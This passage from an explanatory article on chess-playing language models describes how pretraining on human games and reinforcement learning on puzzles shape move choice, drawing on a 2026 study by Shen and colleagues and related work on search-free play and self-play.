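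The theory implies that voting should help least with strong players. Their advantage comes partly from calculating several moves ahead, and a model that plays its first choice without searching may not reproduce that calculation. The model then makes errors that the players did not, and lowering the temperature can't remove an error when the model ranks the wrong move first. Weak players calculate less, so the model has less to reproduce, and they make more random errors that voting can remove.

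Network size isn't the only limit on playing strength. Badanin reports that his model beat another public model with 13 times as many weights. He also cites a transformer with 270 million weights that reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 without search. It learned from Stockfish's evaluations of moves, which records of human games don't include.

### What pretraining reaches and what reinforcement learning adds

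Reinforcement learning supplies the missing information by rewarding moves that turn out to be right. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) compare its effect with that of imitation in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They trained transformers of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion weights, on Lichess games from 2022, chosen so that the players' average ratings were spread evenly from 800 to 3000. The models read only moves, each written as the piece, its starting square, its destination and a marker for special cases such as check.

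The models then trained on chess puzzles, each with a single best line of moves. They first learned to write out several possible continuations before choosing one. Four of the model sizes, from 20 million to 680 million weights, then trained with reinforcement learning, receiving a reward of 1 if every move of a solution was right and 0 otherwise. The final test had 1,480 new puzzles in five groups by difficulty. The models rarely solved the hardest group, with puzzle ratings above 2400, so the averages leave it out.

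Even without reinforcement learning, models of every size solved more puzzles when trained on more human games, and the curves had not levelled off within the range that Shen and colleagues studied. How well a model predicted human moves also largely determined how well it did after reinforcement learning. With the largest amounts of reinforcement learning, the rank correlation between prediction loss and final score was −0.99.

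For the smallest of the four sizes, they could estimate what share of puzzles a model would solve after unlimited reinforcement learning. The estimates ranged from 12% to 47%, depending mostly on how well the model had learned to predict human games beforehand. Reinforcement learning can't easily make up for weak pretraining, because a model has to find a right answer occasionally before the reward can reinforce it.

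Shen and colleagues measured the chance that a model solves a puzzle in one attempt and the chance that at least one of 16 attempts solves it. Reinforcement learning raised the single-attempt rate at every model size. For the larger models, the 16-attempt rate stayed nearly flat and sometimes fell slightly, while more pretraining on human games continued to raise it. So reinforcement learning mostly made the models choose correct lines more often, and did much less to increase the number of puzzles they could solve at all.

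A lower sampling temperature explains only part of how reinforcement learning changed the move probabilities of a model with 50 million weights. Raising every probability to a power α and rescaling is the same as sampling at temperature 1/α. After 750 steps of reinforcement learning, the best single value was α = 1.35, a temperature of about 0.74, which accounted for only 17% of the difference between the model's probabilities before and after. Fitting a separate temperature to each position explained about half the difference in a typical position, with wide variation.

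Much of the remaining improvement comes from hard puzzles. On easy ones, reinforcement learning mainly strengthened correct moves that the model already ranked among its top three. On hard ones, it sometimes lifted a correct move from below 5% into the top three. In one example, the model trained on human games gave about 95% of its probability to a wrong move and almost none to the right one. At low temperature, it would have played the wrong move almost every time. Reinforcement learning eventually made the right move the model's first choice, although another wrong move also had substantial probability.

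It also made some errors worse. On hard puzzles, the model's most probable wrong move often became even more probable, while the right move stayed outside the top three. Shen and colleagues give this as one reason why making 16 attempts helped no more than before.

These models were scored on puzzles, so the study can't show whether any of them plays better than the people in its data. Every puzzle position contains a winning or saving idea, whereas a player in a real game doesn't know in advance whether there is one. The reward comes from known solutions, which are not in the game records, so anything the models gain from reinforcement learning is not learned from the records alone.

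Self-play needs no known solutions, because the result of each game serves as the reward. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) applies it to a chess network that plays at up to human master strength without search. The network is called Chessformer but is unrelated to the ChessFormer models above. It learned from an engine that searches, on positions from that engine's games. Because the network is weaker and does not search, it reaches different positions in its own games and is less prepared for them. Self-play trains it on those positions. The ChessFormer theory does not account for such differences, since it assumes that a model meets the same kinds of position in play as in training.
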